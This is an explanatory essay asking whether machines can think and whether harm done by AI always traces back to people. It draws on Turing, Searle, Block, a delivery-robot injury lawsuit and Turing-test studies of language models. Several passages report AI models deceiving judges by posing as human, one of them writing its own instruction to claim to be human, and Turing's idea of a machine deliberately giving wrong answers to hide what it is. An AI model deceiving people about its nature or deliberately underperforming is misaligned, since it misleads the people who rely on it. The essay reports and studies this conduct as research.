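# Whether machines can think, and whether AI harm always traces back to people

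## The argument, its steps and its terms

Philosophers have asked for centuries whether a machine could think. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of reckoning, like adding and subtracting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). The mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its modern form in 1950, when he asked whether a programmed digital computer could pass for a human being in conversation. The question now belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence, a branch of the philosophy of mind. Many people who answer "no" conclude that machines themselves are nothing to fear. They reason that if a computer does not really think, any harm it does and any power it seems to hold over people come from whoever built or used it.

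That reasoning contains two claims. The no-thought claim is that computers do not and cannot genuinely think, whatever they output. The human-control claim is that any harm or domination by machines is really the doing of the people who make or use them. Writers often defend the two together, as the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith did in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Mind Matters' *Computer Takeover Won’t Happen, Say a Scientist and Philosopher* (2022), the book disputes both that AI is becoming capable of human-type thought and that it will run our world. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* similarly argues that language models are tools produced by human expertise, that they have no consciousness or thought of their own, and that the fear of thinking machines is irrational. Andreas Matthias replied there that the essay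 repeats its conclusion several times and offers little evidence for it. Setting out the reasoning in steps at least shows where it would need evidence.

### The five steps

1. Computers only process symbols or data.
2. Processing symbols or data is not thinking.
3. What does not think has no aims of its own.
4. So a machine that does harm is carrying out human aims.
5. So control over the harm, and responsibility for it, lie with people.

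Steps 1 and 2 make up the no-thought claim, and steps 4 and 5 make up the human-control claim. Step 3 connects them by adding that a thing without thought has no aims. Without that step, a machine's lack of thought would not imply anything about who controls it.

An accident on 22 September 2023 shows how the steps work in practice. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* describes a lawsuit by Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, against the robot maker Starship Technologies. According to the suit, a six-wheeled food delivery robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it, struck her lower leg and knocked her down. The suit also says that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, and the campus police report says that the robot drove away and then reversed a second time, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery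 robot company for injuries* (2026). Starship disputes liability and argues that Perez contributed to her own injuries, according to *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, which puts the first hearing in February 2027. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a accident that hurt more people, in which a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus.

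The argument applies to Perez's case as follows. The robot's computer turned sensor readings into motor commands, which is not thinking about a pedestrian. So the robot did not want anything, whether to hurt Perez or to deliver lunch. The only aims involved were those of Starship, its staff and its customers, so any question about who controlled the robot or who is responsible for the injury is about them.

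Defenders of the argument have given reasons for particular steps, several of them in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, the psychologist Trehub (2015) supports step 2 by arguing that no machine has a point of view on the things its symbols refer to, and that people looking at the output provide the referents themselves. The philosopher Alva Noë goes further in Aeon's *Can computers think?* and denies that computers do anything at all. On that view, "the robot knocked her down" is shorthand, as "the hammer broke the vase" is. An answer to the Edge question, posted on the blog Rough Type, states step 4 most bluntly, saying that thinking machines will "continue to do the bidding of their human programmers".

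The social psychologist Baumeister (2015) makes the fullest case for step 3, though he rejects the no-thought claim. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, he grants that machines think but argues that they don't want anything. Evolution shaped living things to keep themselves alive, so they care what happens, whereas a computer is not alive and cares about nothing. In his view, a computer could become a threat only by making choices against its programmer's wishes. That would take something like free will, which would require the computer at least to re-program itself in ways that nobody had programmed in advance. Otherwise it "is just carrying out built-in instructions".

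Baumeister arrives at something close to steps 4 and 5 without steps 1 and 2, so his case would hold even if machines were proved to think. And if having aims doesn't require thought, proving that machines don't think would settle nothing about control.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is also weak. If the robot has no aims, the harm did not come from its aims, but the robot need not have been carrying out anyone else's either. A loose roof tile, for example, has no aims and carries out nobody's. Presumably no one at Starship wanted to injure a parking attendant. A defender can answer that step 4 makes a weaker claim, that people built the robot and sent it out for their own purposes, and that the injury happened while it was serving those purposes. This claim is easier to defend, but step 5 then needs more support, because someone who pursues an aim does not automatically control everything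 that happens along the way.

### From written rules to AI agents

Whether "built-in instructions" is a good description of a machine depends on how people made it.

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. In the simplest picture, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of early theories of mind, the list is a table of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state T and produces output O". For example, a delivery robot might have a rule that if it is *reversing* and its rear sensor detects an object within half a metre, it goes into the state *stopped* and applies the brakes. A programmer wrote each rule but may not foresee how a thousand rules will combine, and a missing rule can do as much damage as a bad one.

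A neural network is a very large formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a robot detect pedestrians with one, engineers collect pictures, label the ones that contain people, and feed them through the network, whose first answers are little better than guesses. A training program measures how wrong the answers were and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the network gives mostly correct answers, even on pictures that were not in the training set, although nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like. It still runs on an ordinary computer that multiplies and adds, so step 1 still holds, but its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. An engineer can point to the line of a program that makes the robot brake at half a metre, but if the network mistakes a crouching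 person for a rubbish bin, there is no such line. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe such systems as often "under-specified": they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, and people can be less certain of what they will do than with traditional software.

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building a reply piece by piece. Further training then adjusts the network's weights until it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing the text it receives. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific assessment, reports that improvements in capability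 come increasingly from refining models for specific tasks after the initial training on datasets.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a task without anyone approving each one. The model's output can include a command, such as a web search or an instruction to a vehicle. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next command. Porter and colleagues write that such systems can accomplish complex goals independently over long periods. For example, a courier firm might give an agent the task of delivering forty lunches across a campus by one o'clock. The agent assigns robots to orders, receives a report that a path is closed, and sends three robots through a parking structure instead. If one of them hits somebody there, it will have been following a route that no person chose, although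 a person set the goal.

### Four things "think" can mean

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on a loosely defined word. *Nobody Would Ever Ask A Machine What It Thinks*, one of the Edge answers, argues that "I think it's raining" and "I think I am Napoleon" use the same verb for entirely different things, and asks which of them a machine might someday do.

To think can mean to reason from a problem to a correct answer. In *They Don't Think Socially*, the linguist Enfield (2015) calls this the "pocket-calculator sense" of the word, in which thinking is computing an output from an input. A robot that works out the shortest safe route to a dormitory thinks in this sense, and anyone can check this by looking at the route.

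Understanding, which is harder to check, means grasping what words or symbols mean, as opposed to handling them correctly. Everyday speech blurs the difference. When McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that the robots too often "just don't understand the rules of the road", the complaint is about how they drive, and it presumably wouldn't apply to a robot that drove better. Philosophers usually also require that something inside the robot be about crossings and pedestrians in the way that a person's belief is about the weather. They call this aboutness intentionality, which in this use has nothing to do with doing something on purpose. Trehub holds that a machine's symbols have only derived intentionality, the kind that a printed word has because readers give it a meaning.

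Being conscious, by contrast, means having experiences. If the robot is conscious, there is something it is like for it to bump into a leg. Some people use "thinking" to mean pursuing goals. Behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches an outcome by different routes as conditions change, whether or not it involves wanting or feeling anything. A robot that finds a van across its path, goes round it and arrives at the same door is behaving this way.

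The argument can go wrong by switching between these senses. Trehub's reason for step 2 concerns understanding, while step 3 concerns aims. Showing that the robot understands nothing does not show that it pursues nothing, since anyone can see it go round the van. The defender needs a further premise, that a real aim requires understanding, consciousness or (on Baumeister's view) a life to preserve, and that the robot's behaviour with the van only resembles having an aim. The critic answers that behaviour that only resembles having an aim may still be enough to hurt someone.

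### Functionalism and its rival

How to judge step 2 depends on what a mental state is. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to how one might count anything that traps or kills mice as a mousetrap, and anything that stores information for later use as a memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately simplified account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In people, a certain kind of nerve activity may play this role. On this view, if a silicon state played the same role in an android, the android would be in pain too.

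Some early functionalists, most notably Hilary Putnam, modelled the mind on the tables of rules that define a program. A belief that it will rain would then be a machine state that leads to taking an umbrella if the machine is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. Functionalism differs from the cruder idea that a mind is just a set of outward behaviours, because it holds that what a state does depends on the other states around it. For a functionalist, step 2 cannot be true simply because the processing takes place in a computer. It does not follow that Starship's robot thinks. The robot would need internal states with the right network of causes and effects, and a brake rule is far from enough to count as a belief.

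On the rival view, only living brains think. One version is the identity thesis, which says that each type of mental state is a particular type of state of the nervous system. This seems to entail that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs and desires, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Functionalists have called this chauvinism about species, although some philosophers reply that the identity thesis is less exclusive than it looks. Baumeister ties wanting to life and survival rather than to nerve tissue, so he is close to the rival view about aims but not about thinking. Someone who says that only brains think has to explain what a brain supplies that a computer with the same organisation would lack. A functionalist has to make it plausible that the organisation is enough, and that any state that plays the role of pain or belief is pain or belief.

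### Four things "traces back to people" can mean

The phrase "traces back to people" in the human-control claim is also ambiguous. Applied to Perez's injury, it may mean that people caused the injury, ordered it, could have prevented it, or are to blame or must pay for it.

It is easiest to show that people caused the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the causes of the injury include the engineers who wrote the reversing software, whoever decided to run robots on the campus, Perez, because she walked where she did, and the robot. People are among the causes of anything a machine does, so this version of the claim is easy to defend but not very informative.

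Showing that someone ordered the harm requires much more. The complaint is against Starship and an unnamed remote operator, and alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or actively steered the robot backwards into Perez's path. If the operator steered it, someone ordered the robot to reverse, but that is not the same as ordering it to hit her. If the software chose the movement, nobody ordered the robot to reverse.

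The allegation that the operator failed to intervene is about prevention. Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* allows only a business to run such a robot, and only if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. An agent can be capable of monitoring the robot without actually watching it. An operator who had the means to stop the robot but only two seconds to use them could have prevented the injury in the sense of having the controls, but hardly in the sense of having enough time.

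Blame is also distinct from liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished. On Porter and colleagues' account, an actor is morally responsible only if it was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. Liability can exist without such fault. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives strict liability and vicarious liability as examples. Strict liability attaches to a harm without proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for another's wrong. Perez pleads both strict product liability and negligence, so she could win on the strict liability claim without showing that anybody was careless.

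Arizona's rules for these robots fit the human-control claim, although Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes § 28-1224* (2026) oddly places the duty to yield to pedestrians on the device itself. The section on operators makes the company the operator under traffic law, unless an employee was controlling the robot outside the scope of the job. It excludes customers who merely requested a delivery. Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes § 28-1228* (2026) also requires the company to carry at least $100,000 of liability cover. A legislature can thus guarantee that some person or company pays, whether or not machines can think.

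Legislation cannot change moral responsibility in the same way. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause harm but deny that it can be morally or legally responsible. It has no legal responsibility, they argue, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. This moral argument does not rely on a lack of thought. They conclude that responsibility "must trace back" to people and institutions unless it can simply disappear, so a defender of step 5 has to show that it cannot.

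### Where each case bears on the argument

Turing's imitation game is relevant to step 2 because it replaces the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who handles Chinese symbols by rule without knowing Chinese, is a defence of the same step. Large language models, which people now use every day, are a test case for steps 1 and 2.

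Two older disputes concern step 3 and the move from it to step 4. In them, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel and the philosopher John Searle deny that machines have a will, while Norbert Wiener and Nick Bostrom see danger without one. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tests steps 3 and 4 against the conduct of real AI agents. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, which treats machines as instruments of human power, concerns steps 4 and 5. Autonomous weapons test whether step 5 holds for blame, since a killing may seem to call for blame even though no person meets the conditions for it. The Air Canada chatbot case, the fatal Uber crash and the laws on AI harm test whether step 5 holds for who must pay or face punishment.

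## Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it on the first page. He argues that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which would be absurd. He later calls the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He asks instead whether a digital computer could do well in a guessing game played through typed messages, a question that people could settle by experiment.

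### How the game runs

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man by asking questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. He isn't consistent about the details, and in a later version a man plays the woman's part. Researchers who run the test today usually just ask the interrogator to tell a human from a machine.

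Copeland (2004) writes in *The Essential Turing* that Turing had already described a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier paper. Copeland also quotes Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". So it is probably a mistake to read every sentence of the 1950 paper as a carefully drafted definition.

Typed answers keep physical differences between people and machines out of the contest, while the questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet (the player declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player takes thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives a total that is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine would have to get some sums wrong on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal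 that it was a machine.

Turing admits that the game may be unfair to machines, since a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it loses. Losing would therefore prove little, so he cares only about what it would mean for a machine to play well.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, these figures are part of his forecast, though people often quote them as the pass mark. The machine passes if the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

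### The argument from consciousness

Turing took one objection from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written the sonnet.

Turing replied that this standard leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. If only feeling oneself think can prove that thinking is happening, then the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people follow what he called a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. When the examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, the machine answers that it wouldn't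 scan, and when he suggests "a winter's day", it answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this way.

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, answered Turing in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He rejects Turing's choice between solipsism and accepting the imitation game. People know their own minds directly, he argues, but they can still know other minds indirectly. He also thinks that the oral examination misses Jefferson's point, because the right words can have the wrong causes. If a man picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page, nobody credits him with judgment. On Mays's account, a calculating machine thinks only "by proxy", because its output is meaningless marks until somebody interprets it. Trehub makes much the same point in saying that a machine's symbols have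 only derived intentionality.

A defender of Turing can say that the pin example works only because there is one race. A man who named the winner every year, and could explain his choices under questioning, would be much harder to dismiss, and the oral examination is meant to expose lucky guesses. Mays's indirect knowledge of other minds must also rest largely on what people say and do, which is the evidence used in the game. Mays could add that other people share his kind of body and brain, whereas a machine doesn't. But functionalists and their rivals disagree about whether that likeness matters, and no result in the game would settle the question.

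Turing said that consciousness was mysterious but that he didn't need to solve the mystery to answer his question. That is reasonable if thinking means reasoning well. But if step 2 of the argument is about having experiences, he has changed the subject, as Mays complained.

### Lovelace's objection

The other objection is more important for the human-control claim. It comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Baumeister's remark about built-in instructions is a later version of this idea.

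Turing gives several answers to Lovelace's objection. He says she was describing what the evidence of her time supported. Babbage's Analytical Engine was also universal in design, which means it could imitate any other digital computer if it had enough storage and speed and the right program. If any digital computer can learn or originate something, the Engine could in principle have done so too.

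Turing answers the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprise him frequently, mostly because he works out what to expect in a hurry and gets it wrong. He thinks the claim rests on the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Somebody can know every rule in a program and still not know what the rules will produce. Prediction is even harder for an outsider who sees only the program's output. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

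Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at a machine's results comes from something in him and is no credit to the machine. They would have a point, since dice are surprising too. But surprising results are a problem for the human-control claim even if the machine has originated nothing. On Porter and colleagues' account, people are responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen, so the claim needs some other ground for holding a programmer responsible for a result they couldn't have foreseen. A defender might reply that the programmer could foresee that something would go wrong, even without knowing what it would be.

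Turing's last answer concerns machines that learn. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing around a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to write a program that could play the game. He suggested writing a simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. He defined both signals without assuming that the machine feels anything. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

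Turing argues that a machine can learn even though fixed rules determine how it will react to everything, because the rules that change are lesser, temporary ones. He compares the fixed rules with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the laws under it change. Neural networks work in a similar way, since the training program stays the same while the weights change. Turing also foresaw that, as a result, the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine.

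Lovelace's remark can therefore mean two things. It may mean that whatever a machine does follows from what people put into it, which is still roughly true of a trained network if we count its training data and some random numbers. Or it may mean that people knew how to order the machine to do the particular thing it did, and with a trained network they often didn't. Step 5 needs something closer to the second meaning, but most of its support comes from the first.

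### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that fits Lovelace's remark. He imagines a large team writing down every conversation that somebody could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

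This machine could pass Turing's test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, as Mays had said.

The table would be enormous. Suppose that the interrogator can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn and that the team writes one reply to each. The first exchange needs 1,000 replies. Any of 1,000 new remarks can follow each of those, so the second exchange needs a million more, and the *k*th exchange needs 1,000 to the power *k*. Five exchanges take about 10¹⁵ replies, which a billion people writing one reply a second would finish in about twelve days. Ten exchanges take about 10³⁰ replies, which would take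 the same people about thirty trillion years. By the 27th exchange, the table would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe, a number usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰.

Even that is far too few, because an interrogator can type anything. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ possible messages of fifty characters, and about 10¹⁴³ ways to send two in a row.

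Block knew that his machine was possible only in principle. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But a defender of Turing can instead treat a good performance as evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build the table, so any real machine that holds a long conversation must be doing something other than looking up replies. For example, the largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, fewer than the trillion replies that a table would need for just four exchanges in the example above.

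Block accepts part of this. He says that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did much to produce it. His argument therefore leaves open whether language models are intelligent, but it shows that a transcript can't settle the question and that somebody has to examine how the models work internally.

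### Language models take the test

Block also worried that human judges are easy to fool. His example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It searches for key words and fills in stock replies. If the user mentions their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

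In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) compared modern language models with systems including ELIZA. They used the three-party form, in which a judge chats with two hidden participants at the same time (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). After five minutes, the judge had to say which of the two was human. The study's participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from an online recruitment service. Some of the models received a persona prompt telling them to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

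| System | Persona prompt | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person, and they couldn't reliably tell Llama from a real person. Without it, both models did much worse. Turing's forecast that a machine would fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time makes a poor pass mark, because both models reached that rate even without the persona, and a keyword program from the 1960s missed it by only seven points.

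It is also hard to say whose performance this was, because people wrote the persona prompt. *Who are you?* reports that the effect depends strongly on the prompt, and that with the best prompt the older GPT-4 had been taken for human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. By contrast, when Temtsin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo without a time limit, all but one of their participants identified the machine.

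In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried to reduce the experimenters' influence by asking the model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, to write its own role prompt. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail because training data contains much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is about what guessing would produce, and it counted as a pass under the rule they had registered in advance. But with only 36 games, the test would usually have failed to detect a real success rate of 60% among judges. The model also received the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it.

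The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in a total of 23 rounds, and were right in only 2 because they didn't expect the model to write slang well. Passing therefore depends partly on what judges believe about machines, and the same model might fail once judges learned that it could write slang. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, not a general ability to think. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model handled the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

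The passes show that a machine can give fluent, relevant answers to questions nobody prepared it for, well enough that people often can't pick it out in a short chat. Block's table could do this only in a thought experiment. This is good evidence of skill with language, and some evidence of thinking in the sense of working out a suitable answer. It is much weaker evidence of understanding, because judges see only whether the model uses words correctly, not whether it grasps what they mean. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, as Turing would have agreed.

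It also doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone. In the Finnish test, the researchers asked for the deception, so the aim came from people, as step 4 says. But the model supplied part of the plan by writing the instruction to claim to be human if asked.

### Noë's objection

Alva Noë thinks no score in the game could matter, because computers don't do anything and so don't play it. In his Aeon essay *Rage against the machine*, he argues that Turing made the idea of a thinking machine plausible by substituting typed text for speech, and games for human life. Text suits a computer because it can be specified exactly, whereas speech is a bodily activity closer to dancing. Games have fixed rules and scores, while in life people argue about the rules as they go along.

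Noë argues that human skill always includes resistance. A piano requires certain hand movements, and music comes out of the pianist's struggle against the instrument. Speakers likewise question each other's words and change the language by using it. He says computers have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

In a comment on Leiter Reports (2024), a philosophy blog, Siddharth Muthukrishnan sets the argument out in steps and objects to the premise that something thinks or acts only if its actions are inseparable from reflection on why and how to act. He argues that this is far too strong because much human activity wouldn't count as thinking or doing either. Someone who adds up a bill without reflecting on why or how is presumably still adding. The complaint about text has a similar problem, since people who know each other only through letters still think when they write.

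Noë also says that any intelligence around a pencil or a calculator belongs to its users and inventors, and that the same is true of digital technology. This is plainly right for the lookup table, because a person wrote every line. But when a trained model fools the judge, no person chose the sentence that did so, even if we decline to say that the computer "did" it.

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a harder test that partly answers the complaint about text. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything people can do with their bodies as well as with words. He proposed it partly because of Searle's argument that a mindless manipulator of symbols could pass the typed version undetected. Harnad thought his robot would escape that argument, but he also held that no Turing test, however demanding, can guarantee that a body has a mind.

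## Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, the hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't, although the story doesn't mention it. The program infers this from a stored "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a machine running such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that such a machine understood nothing, and that no machine could understand anything just by running a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

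### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. The English rules are the program. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

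Searle also imagines receiving stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To someone outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, even though he does everything a computer running the program would do. He concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories either, whatever language they are in.

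Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, and said that his French was worse than his English and his German worse still. But he held that his car and his adding machine understand nothing at all, and that the same is true of the computer. He thinks people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, which makes the metaphor natural. This is close to step 4, which says that a harmful machine is carrying out human aims, but Searle is only explaining how people talk.

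Searle calls his target strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program has a mind simply because it runs that program. This is a version of functionalism that defines a mental state by its role in a computation. He does not object to weak AI, which uses computer models as tools for studying the mind, much as meteorologists use them to study the weather.

### The formal version

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduces the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

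1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

In Searle's argument, syntax means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. Programs are formal because their rules refer only to the form of the symbols, so the same program can run on any hardware that can carry it out, including, in his example, old beer cans wired together. Minds have contents because thoughts are about things, such as an election. The Chinese Room supports the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics.

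Searle backs up that premise with another story, in which the man in the room gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. The shuffling of symbols is the same either way, so it doesn't determine what the symbols are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle later said that one could even interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. David Chalmers and Ned Block answered that a computer would have gone into different states if its input had been different, in ways that the program specifies, and a wall wouldn't. That seems right about the wall, but it doesn't fully answer the chess story, because rules can specify what the man does next without specifying what the symbols refer to. However, the symbols in the chess story have no connection with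 actual games of chess, and many of Searle's critics think that meaning comes from such connections.

Chalmers also parodied the formal argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. A recipe isn't crumbly, but following it produces something that is. Similarly, a program does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical system of causes and effects.

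Searle replies that a believer in strong AI can't appeal to the physics of the computer, because on that view the hardware doesn't matter. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the special properties of silicon, but a weaker one to someone who relies on the pattern of causes and effects that any machine running the program must have, whether it is made of chips or beer cans.

Searle held that some machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He denied that the Chinese Room proved, or was meant to prove, that machines can't think, though people often cite it as such a proof. He wrote that whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials was "up for grabs". He also didn't deny that programs can behave intelligently, since his story assumes that the Chinese answers are perfect. A machine that won Turing's imitation game every time would therefore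 be no evidence against him, and his argument can't be used to predict what machines will be unable to do.

### The systems reply

The most common reply is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, like the central processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers. Some defenders say that he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that their only reason for saying so is that the right answers come out, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He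 adds that digestion can also be described as information processing, so by this standard his stomach might understand something.

The memorising answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Jack Copeland thinks this is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example that when we catch a cricket ball, modules in our brains solve tensor equations that most of us couldn't solve ourselves. The philosopher David Cole makes a related point by imagining that people outside the room ask personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be about Searle, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody else, a "virtual mind" distinct from Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean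 as a person with different memories, who denies knowing any Chinese.

So the man can't rule out an understanding of Chinese just because he finds none in himself, but these replies don't show that it exists. A novel also specifies details about a character, such as height and what the character ate for breakfast, and nobody thinks that the printed book understands them.

### Robots and simulated brains

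Other critics accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but propose putting it in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can find hamburgers and pick them up. Searle says this already concedes his main point, because it adds something to the handling of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

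Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who largely built the computational theory of mind that Searle was attacking, replied that this shows only that a connection running through a little man is the wrong kind, and that other kinds might still give the symbols a meaning. That is a fair criticism, and the man's ignorance may not matter, because the robot as a whole is connected with hamburgers whether or not he knows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers around 1980 were coming to think that words get their meaning at least partly from causal links to the world, while Searle continued to tie meaning to consciousness. The robot reply is convincing only to people who hold the first view, and it doesn't apply to a computer that has no contact with the world.

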